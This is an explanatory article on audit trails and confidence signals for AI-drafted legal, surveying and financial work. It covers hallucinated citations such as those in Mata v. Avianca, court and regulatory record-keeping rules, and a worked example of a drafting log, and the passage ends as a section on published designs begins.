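# Audit trails and confidence signals for AI-drafted legal and other regulated professional work

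## What are audit trails and confidence signals, and what problem do they address?

Audit trails and confidence signals are safeguards for professional documents that an AI system has helped to draft. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what the system received, what it produced and what people then did with the output. A confidence signal is anything on the user's screen that indicates how likely an output is to be right, such as a score, a highlight over a doubtful sentence, or the phrase "I'm not sure". Both are useful to lawyers, surveyors and financial advisers because in these professions a named person often signs the finished document and is accountable for it.

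Lawyers keep that responsibility when AI writes the first draft. George Cardona, chief trial counsel of the State Bar of California, said in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* that attorneys "remain responsible for their work product" with or without generative AI. Lawyers have long signed drafts written by others, mostly junior colleagues. But a junior who cannot find an authority will usually say so, whereas a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) may cite one that does not exist, in perfect citation form. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who collects court cases involving such errors, explained in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template. No lawyer knows every past case, so a lawyer can only tell whether a cited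 case is real by checking it.

Medicine has the same problem. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* covers an audit in *The Lancet* of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, of which the auditors classed 4,046 as fabricated. The fabricated references matched the topic of the paper, followed the correct format and credited real researchers. In one urology paper, the auditors checked 30 references and found that 18 were fabricated. The audit cannot prove that AI wrote them, although the rate of fabrication began to climb in mid-2024, about when papers drafted with ChatGPT would have started to reach print. In consulting, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* AI hallucinations that a publication by the advisory firm KPMG contained invented material.

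### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known legal example is a lawsuit that Roberto Mata filed against the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the response with ChatGPT and wrote it, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury because Schwartz was not allowed to practise in that court.

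In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel found that LoDuca had read the document for style and had not looked at any of the cases it cited. "I was basically looking for a flow," LoDuca testified. He had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and assumed the research was sound. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they found did not support Mata's argument. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he filed excerpts that had also come from ChatGPT.

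One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, bore the names of real judges, but its docket number and page reference belonged to two other cases. Castel thought the excerpts superficially consistent with real decisions, but he called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", so a lawyer who had read it with any care would probably have noticed. *Varghese* also cited some real cases for things they do not contain, including *In re Rimstat*, which is about sanctions for attorney misconduct.

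In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He based the penalty on bad faith and wrote that matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up soon after the first challenge.

Schwartz had a warning when he searched for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. He reasoned that the case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it did not occur to him that ChatGPT could make a case up. Castel could not tell from the testimony whether this search came before the original filing in March or only before the excerpts were filed at the end of April, so he left the question open in a footnote. A time-stamped log would have shown when Schwartz searched.

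### How many cases, and how much use

Charlotin began his public database of such cases in April 2025. A copy dated 17 May 2026 held 1,455 cases, and the June report in The Straits Times gave a total of about 1,600, from 35 countries. James Bryan Williams (2026) put the figure at over 2,293 in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI. The latest count, in Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, is 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

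Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is not exhaustive, and he calls it a work in progress. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and searches, and he covers the United States best because its court records are easiest to get. Counts also vary with the rule for inclusion. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October, while Charlotin had 59 in June.

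Most of the people involved have no lawyer, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 cases with licensed lawyers. LawDistrict, an online legal-forms service, found that 53% of 3,609 errors in American cases were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

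American courts produced 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But the quarterly totals that Robert reports for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. The recent totals may still rise as he learns of older decisions, and a fall in invented cases does not necessarily mean fewer errors overall. Hicks cites new tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Those mistakes can pass for ordinary legal writing, and the cases cited are real.

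The documented cases are very few compared with the volume of litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a software vendor's blog post, calculates one documented case for every 41,000 cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023, and Charlotin himself does not think there are that many. But this ratio is not an error rate for AI drafting, because the denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI and the numerator omits errors that no judge noticed or wrote about. The numerator also omits errors in advice that never reaches a court, which is most of what surveyors and financial advisers produce and much of what lawyers do.

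How many lawyers now work this way is hard to pin down. The highest figures come from companies that sell software to them:

- LexisNexis' *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026) has 94% of 543 British legal professionals using AI for legal work, 74% of them (as a share of all respondents) at least weekly and 34% daily. Some 53% use it for drafting.
- Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) has 86% of American in-house legal teams using generative AI, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024.
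- Relativity's *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026) gives 80.5% of legal professionals in a study across 20 countries.

Other surveys report lower figures. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reports that slightly more than 50% of surveyed law school alumni from the class of 2022 regularly used AI at work. Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, reports that 28% of American firms with 20 or more lawyers have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Williams cites a survey in which organization-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026.

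These figures conflict less than they seem to, since a lawyer can use a chatbot every week at a firm that has not rolled out any AI tools. Lawyers can also use AI often but for few tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Human Dimension Of AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 81% of more than 500 legal professionals used AI at least weekly, but only 26% used it across a wide range of tasks. The firm does not claim that its sample is representative. Policies also vary with firm size. Blake reports that 95% of firms with 150 or more lawyers have clear policies on AI in client matters, compared with 26% of lawyers who practise alone.

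### An example: the memorandum on a late claim

Most drafting is more ordinary than *Mata*. Suppose a client wants to sue over something that happened several years ago, and an associate asks her firm's AI tool for a memorandum on whether the claim is out of time. The tool searches a legal database, passes the results to a language model and returns a four-page memorandum concluding that the client can still sue.

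The draft cites three cases. The first is real and relevant, the second does not exist, and the third is real, but the court never made the ruling the draft attributes to it. The draft also omits a decision that binds the court where the client would sue, and that decision may well reverse the draft's conclusion.

The invented case is a fabricated citation, often called a hallucination. It and the misdescribed case are errors of commission, which are mistakes present in the text. The missing decision is an error of omission, something the text should include but doesn't. Williams thinks this difference determines what review can achieve. A reviewer can check an error of commission against the source, but nothing in the output shows what is missing, so to find it she must redo the research the tool was meant to spare her. The missing decision is a realistic example, since he mentions a New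 York judge who named disregard of controlling appellate authority as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

If the associate sends the memorandum to her supervising partner as it stands, she relies on it. Reliance means acting on an output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the tool. She may distrust the tool and still rely on it because the partner wants the answer by noon. Appropriate reliance means accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong, so here she would keep the apt case, strike out the invented one and correct the misdescribed one. It would be overreliance to keep the invented case, and underreliance to strike out the apt one, perhaps because the fake beside it had shaken her confidence. Williams notes that researchers can measure both by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The missing decision doesn't fit this scheme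 well, because the draft contains nothing about it to accept or reject.

A confidence signal could help her sort the good from the bad if it is at least somewhat calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers that a tool gives at 80% confidence should be right. (Researchers who study how people work with machines also use the word for how well a person's trust in a tool matches what the tool can do.) A badly calibrated signal could do harm, for instance by putting a reassuring green mark beside the invented case.

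The audit trail has several parts. Provenance is information about where a passage came from: the model, the prompt (the associate's request), the sources the tool retrieved and any later human edits. The reviewer record shows who checked the draft, what they checked, what they changed and what they approved. An attestation is a signed statement that something was done, such as a lawyer's certification that they reviewed a filing, which some court rules now require. LoDuca's signature in *Mata* was an attestation, but a reviewer record would have shown no check of any authority behind it. Williams argues that even an honest signature shows only that a review took place, and that the quality of the review depends on how often the tool fails and how often reviewers catch the failures.

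Applied to the memorandum, the two safeguards cover different ground.

| In the draft | What a record could help to explain afterwards | What a confidence signal might flag beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Real, apt case | Where the tool found it, and whether the associate opened it | Ideally nothing; a false alarm invites underreliance |
| Invented case | That no retrieved source contains it, which points to the model as its origin | The citation, if the model's confidence in it is low |
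| Misdescribed case | Whether the model garbled the opinion, never had its text, or a person changed the sentence later | The sentence about the ruling, if the signal works sentence by sentence |
| Missing controlling decision | Whether the search failed to find it, or found it and the model left it out | No passage to mark; at most a low score for the whole memorandum |

The middle column assumes the firm kept a full audit trail. If it kept only the prompt and the finished draft, it could show that the invented case was already in the text when the associate received it, but it would learn almost nothing about why the controlling decision was missing. Even with a full trail, somebody who knows the law has to notice the omission before using the search results to explain it.

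The right-hand column is more speculative, especially for the misdescribed case. A single confidence score can combine a well-supported claim that the case exists with an unsupported account of its ruling. Existence is also easier to test. The misdescribed case would pass a citation look-up, which Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records, recommends for catching fake cases. For misstated cases, Hicks recommends reading the opinion carefully.

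### Later questions and present decisions

An audit trail helps people who later need to know how a draft was produced and checked. The client may want to know why the firm said he could sue, and an insurer, a regulator or a judge considering sanctions may want to know what the associate did before she passed the draft on. Williams gives sanctions proceedings as a reason to record provenance, because someone must then reconstruct the input documents, tool version and prompt. A confidence signal helps the associate decide what to check while she is reviewing the draft.

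An audit trail can succeed where a confidence signal fails, and vice versa. The firm could keep a flawless log of the memorandum and still send out bad advice. A well-placed highlight could lead the associate to look up the invented case and delete it, but without a log, nobody could prove a year later that she had. An audit trail can run to thousands of lines, since few people will read it and those who do will have time, while a confidence signal has to make sense at a glance to someone with a deadline.

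A firm can also combine audit trails with confidence signals by logging which signals the tool displayed and what the user did next. The log would protect an associate who checked the invented case after the tool flagged it as doubtful, but it would reflect badly on one who approved the memorandum forty seconds after seeing the flag.

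## Which records do the rules require?

The rules on AI-assisted professional work call for four kinds of record. Courts mostly rely on a signature, though some also want a declaration about how the author used AI. Surveyors must write down why they consider an AI output reliable enough to use. The fullest record is a stored log of prompts and outputs, which regulators sometimes suggest but seldom require.

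### Signatures

The American Bar Association, whose model rules are the basis for the states' rules of professional conduct, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). The opinion is advisory and does not require lawyers to keep prompts or outputs. Under it, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, comparing its summaries with her own reading, may not need to read the whole set herself. She would be wise to keep a note of the test, because she may later have to explain why she did not read every contract.

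New York's state courts adopted their own rule, Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) lets lawyers and litigants use AI to prepare court papers. Its stated policy is that they should not have to disclose this use, because their duties "already apply to all submissions, regardless of whether AI tools were used."

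Individual judges may still make their own rules on AI for their courtrooms, and the order encourages those who do to adopt the model rule in its appendix. Under the model rule, anyone who used AI must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, the person "certifies that such a review has been conducted". The signature is the only record of the review that the rule requires, so the signer need not state who looked up the cases, when, or in which database.

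The day after the rule took effect, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) issued a notice attributing this duty of careful review to Part 161 itself. In the order, however, those words appear only in the model rule, so they bind people only where a judge has adopted it. The difference matters less in practice than it may seem. The New York State Bar Association article *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* points out that a lawyer's signature in New York already certifies a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so filing an invented case without looking it up is a problem whether or not a judge has adopted the model rule.

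Neither text helps much with the associate's memorandum on the late claim. Part 161 covers documents that a lawyer or party prepares for submission to a court, but her memorandum goes to a partner and then perhaps to a client. If she turned it into a brief, the model rule would clearly cover the invented case and arguably the invented ruling in the real case. It would not cover the missing decision, because leaving out a decision is not fabrication, although her other professional duties might.

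In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts, consulted in February 2026 on whether lawyers should declare their use of AI. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed no new rule for statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claims) or skeleton arguments (written outlines of legal argument), as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The regulator of solicitors had already applied this idea to Garfield Law, a firm that produces simple court documents with an AI platform, by requiring it to designate solicitors who remain accountable.

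The final report, dated 29 October 2026 in Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), makes 15 recommendations and keeps to this position. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026), the Council wants the court rules to make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for the document. It also wants a new practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the rules. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* describes this as consolidating the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility. None of it is in force yet. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules must first consider the recommendations, and Gowling WLG thinks changes could come in April.

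Guidance for English judges from October 2025, quoted by the Civil Justice Council, says lawyers generally have no reason to mention responsible use of AI. But judges may need to ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have independently verified research or citations from a chatbot. Notes will help a lawyer answer that question months after filing.

### Declarations of AI use

Several American federal courts require parties to disclose AI use when they file, and the Civil Justice Council's interim report collects examples. In the Northern District of Texas, a party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, under a prescribed heading, and the judge can order the party to identify the specific parts prepared with AI. In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order of May 2025 requires a filer who used generative AI to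 disclose it, identify "precisely what portion or portions" contain generated content, name the tool and explain how they used it, and certify that every citation is accurate.

Judge Vernon Broderick, who sits in the Manhattan federal court that decided *Mata*, also requires a certification in his standing orders, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court rules in December 2025. Lawyers who use generative AI only for research are exempt, but those who omit a required certification risk sanctions or having the document struck out. A Manhattan lawyer could therefore have to provide a certification with a brief in federal court but file the same brief in a nearby state court without mentioning AI.

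Arteaga's order comes close to requiring a provenance record. After revising a brief for two weeks, a lawyer can hardly tell which passages came from the model unless the software kept the drafts or she marked the passages as she went. The order doesn't tell lawyers to keep drafts, though, so a lawyer could rely on memory, which may be wrong.

Opponents of declarations doubt that anyone can define "use" well enough. The NYSBA article, which discusses a bill in the New York Assembly, quotes the lawyer Carolyn Elefant on a similar federal proposal from 2024. She asked whether a lawyer uses generative AI when they consider a suggested phrase but reject it, or when they accept it and later rewrite all but a few words. The Civil Justice Council worried that it will be hard to tell when a lawyer has used AI as it becomes part of ordinary legal software, and that a declaration might lead to further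 questions and delay. The Council also feared that naming the tool could seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

Declarations do have a benefit, though it shrinks as AI use becomes routine. The Council noted that a declaration from someone without a lawyer would at least alert the court that the material might be inaccurate or fictitious. The same is true of a lawyer's brief, and an opponent with limited time might check the citations in a declared brief first. If nearly every brief carries a declaration, though, it does very little to help readers decide which ones to check.

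Singapore's court guidance, as the Civil Justice Council summarizes it, requires no declaration in advance, but a court may ask someone to declare that they complied with the guidance if they used AI.

New South Wales is stricter than any of these. Under the Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23, an affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. Lawyers who use AI for written submissions must verify in the submissions that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. The duty to keep records of prompts applies only to experts. They need the court's permission to draft a report with generative AI, and those who get it must keep records of how they used the tool, such as the prompts and settings, and identify those records in an annexure to the report.

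#### Witnesses and experts in England

The Civil Justice Council's final report treats evidence differently from argument, because a witness statement should contain the witness's own words. It recommends that witnesses of fact declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Under the definitions quoted in Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), AI generates content when it produces or modifies it, even unintentionally, and influences content when it "affects its selection, analysis, development or evaluation" without producing it.

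This is broader than the February proposal, which covered generating content, including by strengthening, diluting or rephrasing what the witness said. The final recommendation would also have the witness make the declaration, whether or not they have a lawyer, whereas in February the Civil Justice Council proposed that the lawyer should make it in many cases. Lawyers who sign statements for procedural purposes would be exempt.

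Lewis Silkin worries that the word "influenced" might cover a lawyer who uses AI to analyse interview transcripts or to put raw evidence in chronological order. The Society for Computers & Law gives an example closer to what the Council seems to have had in mind. An employee asks an AI assistant to turn notes on a failed software project into a polished account, and the assistant's draft stresses some events over others or makes one event sound more clearly like the cause of another. The employee could correct every factual error and still be unable to sign the declaration. The Council wants the rules to list activities that can influence content, which should settle some of these cases.

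A witness must know what her lawyers' software did with her interview to sign honestly. In February, the Council warned that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers were required to keep notes or audio of the interview. The recommendations, as law firms report them, do not include this duty. Lewis Silkin advises firms to "keep underlying records" in case someone challenges the declaration later.

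Experts may use AI to shape the substance of their reports, but under the recommendations they would have to declare it and give enough information for others to test their methods. Law firms differ slightly on whether this includes the name of the tool. Gowling WLG says experts should disclose it, while Lewis Silkin reports that they need to do so only where scrutiny requires it. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, in which 20% had used AI in their expert work.

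Lewis Silkin describes a 2026 family case, *Cornwall Council v M*, in which an expert told the court she had used AI as an administrative tool and had reviewed, amended and verified all the content. She had actually used it more extensively, and her evidence contained errors and some of the AI's own commentary, including a remark that one version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Partly for this reason, the judge could not place significant weight on her evidence. The leftover commentary revealed her wider use of AI, but a more careful editor would have deleted it. A duty to disclose the prompts would have made her account easier to test.

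### Written assessments

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the profession's international standards body, requires its members and the firms it regulates to explain in writing their reliance on AI. The requirement is in the professional standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), which applies from 9 March 2026 in every country, except where local law conflicts with it.

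The standard applies only to AI outputs with a "material impact" on a surveying service. Pullinger and Rowlands give as examples a summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report, a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. A surveyor or firm that expects AI to have a material impact must record that conclusion and the reasons for it. The standard does not require a record from someone who concludes that the impact is not material, so the easiest way to avoid the paperwork is to reach that conclusion.

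Once the standard applies, the surveyor must decide whether the output is reliable and document the decision in writing. The document must cover:

- any relevant assumptions;
- the main concerns about reliability, including concerns about the underlying data, with a reason for each;
- whether anything could lessen each concern;
- the effect on the reliability of the output as a whole, with a conclusion on whether the surveyor can reasonably use it for its purpose.

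A named, qualified surveyor must prepare the document or supervise its preparation, and accept responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor concludes that the output is unfit for use, she must tell the client in writing and give her reasons or a summary of them.

Suppose a surveyor uses an AI tool to summarize twenty years of maintenance reports on an office block. She might record that she assumed the tool could read every scanned page, but was concerned about handwritten notes on the older reports and so read those pages herself. She would then conclude that the summary was reliable enough to guide her inspection. A lawyer's signature on a brief conveys only a conclusion like that one. Because the surveyor also records her reasons, a client or a disciplinary panel could dispute a particular step, for instance by showing that the tool had skipped typed pages as well.

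Firms that automate outputs or produce them in high volume don't need to write a decision for each one. Instead, they must check random samples at regular intervals, although they remain accountable for every output. The standard doesn't set a sample size or an interval, so a firm with thousands of automated outputs could check few of them and still argue that it had complied.

Much of the remaining paperwork concerns the firm's choice of tools. Before using an AI system with a material impact, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. A standing policy can meet this requirement. The firm must keep a register of its AI systems that lists each system's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It must also keep a risk register covering bias, errors, gaps in what the firm knows about the system, and what the system does with the firm's data. Staff must update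 the risk register at least quarterly. When buying a system, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as training data and liability. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm must record the risks of not knowing.

This standard entitles clients to more information than most court rules on AI give litigants. Before using AI with a material impact, surveyors must tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. On request, the firm must also provide written information about the type of system, its limitations, the firm's checks before using it, how the firm manages the risks, and "the decisions made about the reliability of the output".

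Even so, Pullinger and Rowlands include no duty to keep prompts or outputs and set no retention period. A client who asks about the office block could receive the surveyor's careful assessment of a summary that the firm has since deleted, and nobody could compare the two.

Financial auditors work under older documentation rules that weren't written for AI but come closer to requiring a reviewer record. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 1215 requires auditors of listed companies to document their procedures, evidence and conclusions so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement can understand them. The file must also show who did the work and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when. Auditors must keep the file for seven years. If an AI tool helped test a set of transactions, the file has to explain the test well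 enough for an unconnected auditor to follow it. Saving the prompt might be a convenient way to do this, but the standard doesn't specifically mention prompts.

### Stored logs

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, has made the plainest official suggestion to store prompts. In the *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report, it writes that firms thinking about using generative AI "may want to consider" monitoring prompts, responses and outputs. This monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs for errors and bias.

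The section uses the word "may" twice before it mentions logs, and it gives no retention period. Its binding requirements come from existing rules. FINRA reminds firms that using generative AI, like using any other technology, can trigger the rules on supervision, communications and recordkeeping. One of these, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, so they must archive an email to a client even if AI wrote it. It is less clear whether a prompt that an adviser types into an internal tool is also a business communication, so a cautious firm may archive prompts too.

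FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track the actions and decisions of AI agents, which carry out several steps on a user's behalf. It warns that long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. The same problem arises with legal tools that search, read and write without supervision.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logging only for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Depending on the system, that could mean much less than a full copy of every prompt and answer. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put their name on them, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the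 organizations that use the systems.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the start dates of the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

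An ordinary drafting tool in a law firm is unlikely to be high-risk. The relevant entry in Annex III covers AI intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A tool sold to judges for deciding whether claims are out of time would probably fall within the entry. The associate's tool would not, even if it ran on the same language model and answered the same question, because its intended user is a lawyer advising a client. Annex III also lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, so some financial firms' tools can be high-risk.

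#### Marking AI-generated text

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect its origin. This requirement applies well beyond high-risk systems. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially change what the user wrote, are exempt. A grammar checker would usually be exempt, but a tool that writes a four-page memorandum from a one-line request would not.

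Deployers have a separate duty to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Confidential advice falls outside the duty because it isn't published. A law firm's online briefing on a new statute might fall within it, but the firm could use the exception if a partner reads and approves the briefing. The firm would be sensible to record who reviewed it, since it may have to show that the exception applies.

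The review exception applies only to the deployer, so a partner's approval does not relieve the software company of its own duty to mark the output. The mark only has to indicate that a machine generated the text, so it does not amount to an audit trail.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 50. The amending law allows a few extra months for the machine-readable marking of output from systems already on the market.

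### Do regulators already require full prompt logs?

The rules on AI do not require lawyers drafting ordinary documents in New York or England to keep every prompt and output. New York's order and the American Bar Association's opinion contain no such requirement. In England, the Civil Justice Council rejected even a general duty to give the court details of the AI tools used, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Surveyors must record much more, but they can comply with their standard without saving any prompts.

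Experts in New South Wales who have permission to use AI must keep records such as prompts. In the US, a regulator suggests that brokers store logs. From December 2027, courts and others that use high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to keep event logs. This duty does not normally apply to a law firm's drafting tool, and a seller who cites it should say so.

Prompts have also come up in English litigation, though in the search for evidence rather than in drafting. The Civil Justice Council expects questions about whether parties that use AI to find relevant documents must disclose their prompts, how they refined them and the sample documents they tested them on. It knew of no dispute on this that had needed a court to intervene. Its final report proposes no change while a separate working group reviews the disclosure rules.

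Firms may still have good reasons to keep logs. A record made at the time makes it easier to prepare an Arteaga-style declaration or a witness's declaration, or to answer a client who asks for a surveyor's reasoning. General duties to keep client files or preserve evidence may also cover some prompts, but those duties depend on the client and the dispute, and they do not require every firm to log everything.

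| Instrument | Who is bound | What record | Binding or advisory | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | American lawyers, through their states' own rules | None specified; verification depends on tool and task | Advisory | None |
| New York Part 161 | State courts, lawyers and litigants | No disclosure of AI use on filing | Binding court policy | None |
| New York model rule | People filing with a judge who has adopted it | Signature certifying review | Binding where adopted | None |
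| Northern District of Texas local rule | Parties filing briefs | Disclosure on the first page | Binding | None stated |
| Judge Arteaga's order | Parties in his cases | Disclosure, generated portions, tool and its use, certified citations | Binding | None stated |
| New South Wales SC Gen 23 | Lawyers, witnesses and experts | Statements on AI use and citations; prompt records from experts with permission | Binding | None stated |
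| English final report, written argument | Lawyers in civil cases | Name of the responsible professional | Recommendation | None reported |
| English final report, evidence | Witnesses of fact and experts | Declaration about AI's effect on the content | Recommendation | None reported |
| RICS standard | Surveyors and regulated firms | Reliability decisions, system register, risk register | Binding since 9 March 2026 | None |
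| PCAOB AS 1215 | Auditors of American listed companies | Work done, evidence, conclusions, reviewer and dates | Binding; not specific to AI | Seven years |
| FINRA oversight report, 2026 | American brokerage firms | Prompt and output logs, model versions | Advisory | None |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | American brokerage firms | Business communications | Binding; not specific to AI | At least three years |
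| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Binding; Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of text generators; deployers publishing on public matters | Machine-readable mark; public disclosure unless the review exception applies | Binding; start date 2 August 2026, later for marking by existing systems | None |

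## What should the record contain, and how is it protected from alteration?

Few of the rules on AI specify what a log must contain, so a firm that keeps one must mostly decide for itself. It can start from the questions that clients, judges and insurers are likely to ask later, such as where an invented case came from, when the lawyer first had reason to doubt it, and whether the version of the tool used to draft the advice was also used on other clients' files.

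The log must show which tool and model the firm used, what the user asked for, what the tool retrieved and returned, what people changed, and who approved the result. Different people and programs do these things at different times, so each gets its own entry. Every entry needs a number, the time and time zone, the client matter, the type of event, the person or program that acted, and the numbers of any earlier entries it depends on. The remaining fields vary with the type of event.

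| Event | What to store | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Exact wording, attached files, tool and model versions, settings, standing instructions | What did the firm ask, and which system did it ask? |
| Retrieval | Search terms, database and its date, all results, the passages that reached the model | Did the tool find the right sources? |
| Output | Full text as the user saw it, with any warnings or confidence signals | Was the error there from the start? |
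| Failure or refusal | The error message or reason | Did the tool fail, or did somebody remove an answer? |
| Source check | Who looked for or opened which source, and the result | When did the firm learn of a problem? |
| Edit | The text before and after, and who changed it | Did a person introduce the error? |
| Approval | Who approved, and exactly which version | Who took responsibility, and for what text? |

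The standing instructions are easy to overlook because the user rarely sees them. A drafting tool usually adds longer instructions from the vendor to a lawyer's one-line request, for example to prefer recent cases or to reach a firm conclusion. If the vendor changes these instructions, the tool may answer the same question differently the next day.

The date of the database matters because laws change. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that a court must apply the version of the law in force when the events occurred, and that transitional provisions can complicate the choice. A claim that arose several years ago may depend on a time limit that the legislature has since amended. If the log stores only the name of the statute, nobody can tell later whether the tool used the old text or the new one.

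### A log for the memorandum

Suppose the associate's tool kept such a log on 3 November. In the hypothetical entries below, *Adams* is the real and relevant case, *Brook* is the invented one, *Carver* is the one the draft misdescribes, and *Dunn* is the binding decision it omits.

| No. | Time | Who or what | Event | Details | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12:04 | Associate | Request | "Is the client's claim out of time? Draft a memorandum." Client's note attached. Tool version 4.2, model version of 15 September, standing instructions version 17 | None |
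| 2 | 09:12:09 | Tool | Retrieval | Searched case database, updated 2 November, for "limitation period discovery of loss". 20 results. Passed the top six to the model, including the full opinion in *Adams* and a summary of *Carver*. *Dunn* ranked 14th | 1 |
| 3 | 09:12:51 | Model | Output | Four-page draft, version 1, concluding that the client can sue. Cites *Adams*, *Brook* and *Carver*. No warnings on screen | 1, 2 |
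| 4 | 09:31:20 | Associate | Source check | Opened *Adams* | 3 |
| 5 | 09:38:47 | Associate | Source check | Searched for *Brook*. No result | 3 |
| 6 | 09:41:02 | Associate | Edit | Deleted *Brook* and the sentence citing it. Saved version 2 | 3, 5 |
| 7 | 11:58:30 | Partner | Approval | Approved version 2 without changes | 6 |

The full log would also hold the text of both versions and the six sources that reached the model.

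*Brook* is in the draft but not among the search results, so it almost certainly came from the model and not the database. The search found *Dunn*, but the tool discarded everything below sixth place, so the model never received it. The model had only a summary of *Carver*, which may be why the draft got the ruling wrong. The vendor could fix some of these faults, for example by passing the model more results or full opinions.

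The associate caught the invented case, and the log would help her prove it. But the log does not show that she opened *Carver*, and the memorandum the partner approved still misdescribes that case and omits *Dunn*. A log records only activity in the software connected to it, so she may have read *Carver* in another program or on paper.

### Published designs

Three recent proposals set out records of this kind. They differ most in whether the record is meant to explain an AI system, a conclusion or a lawyer's use of a tool.

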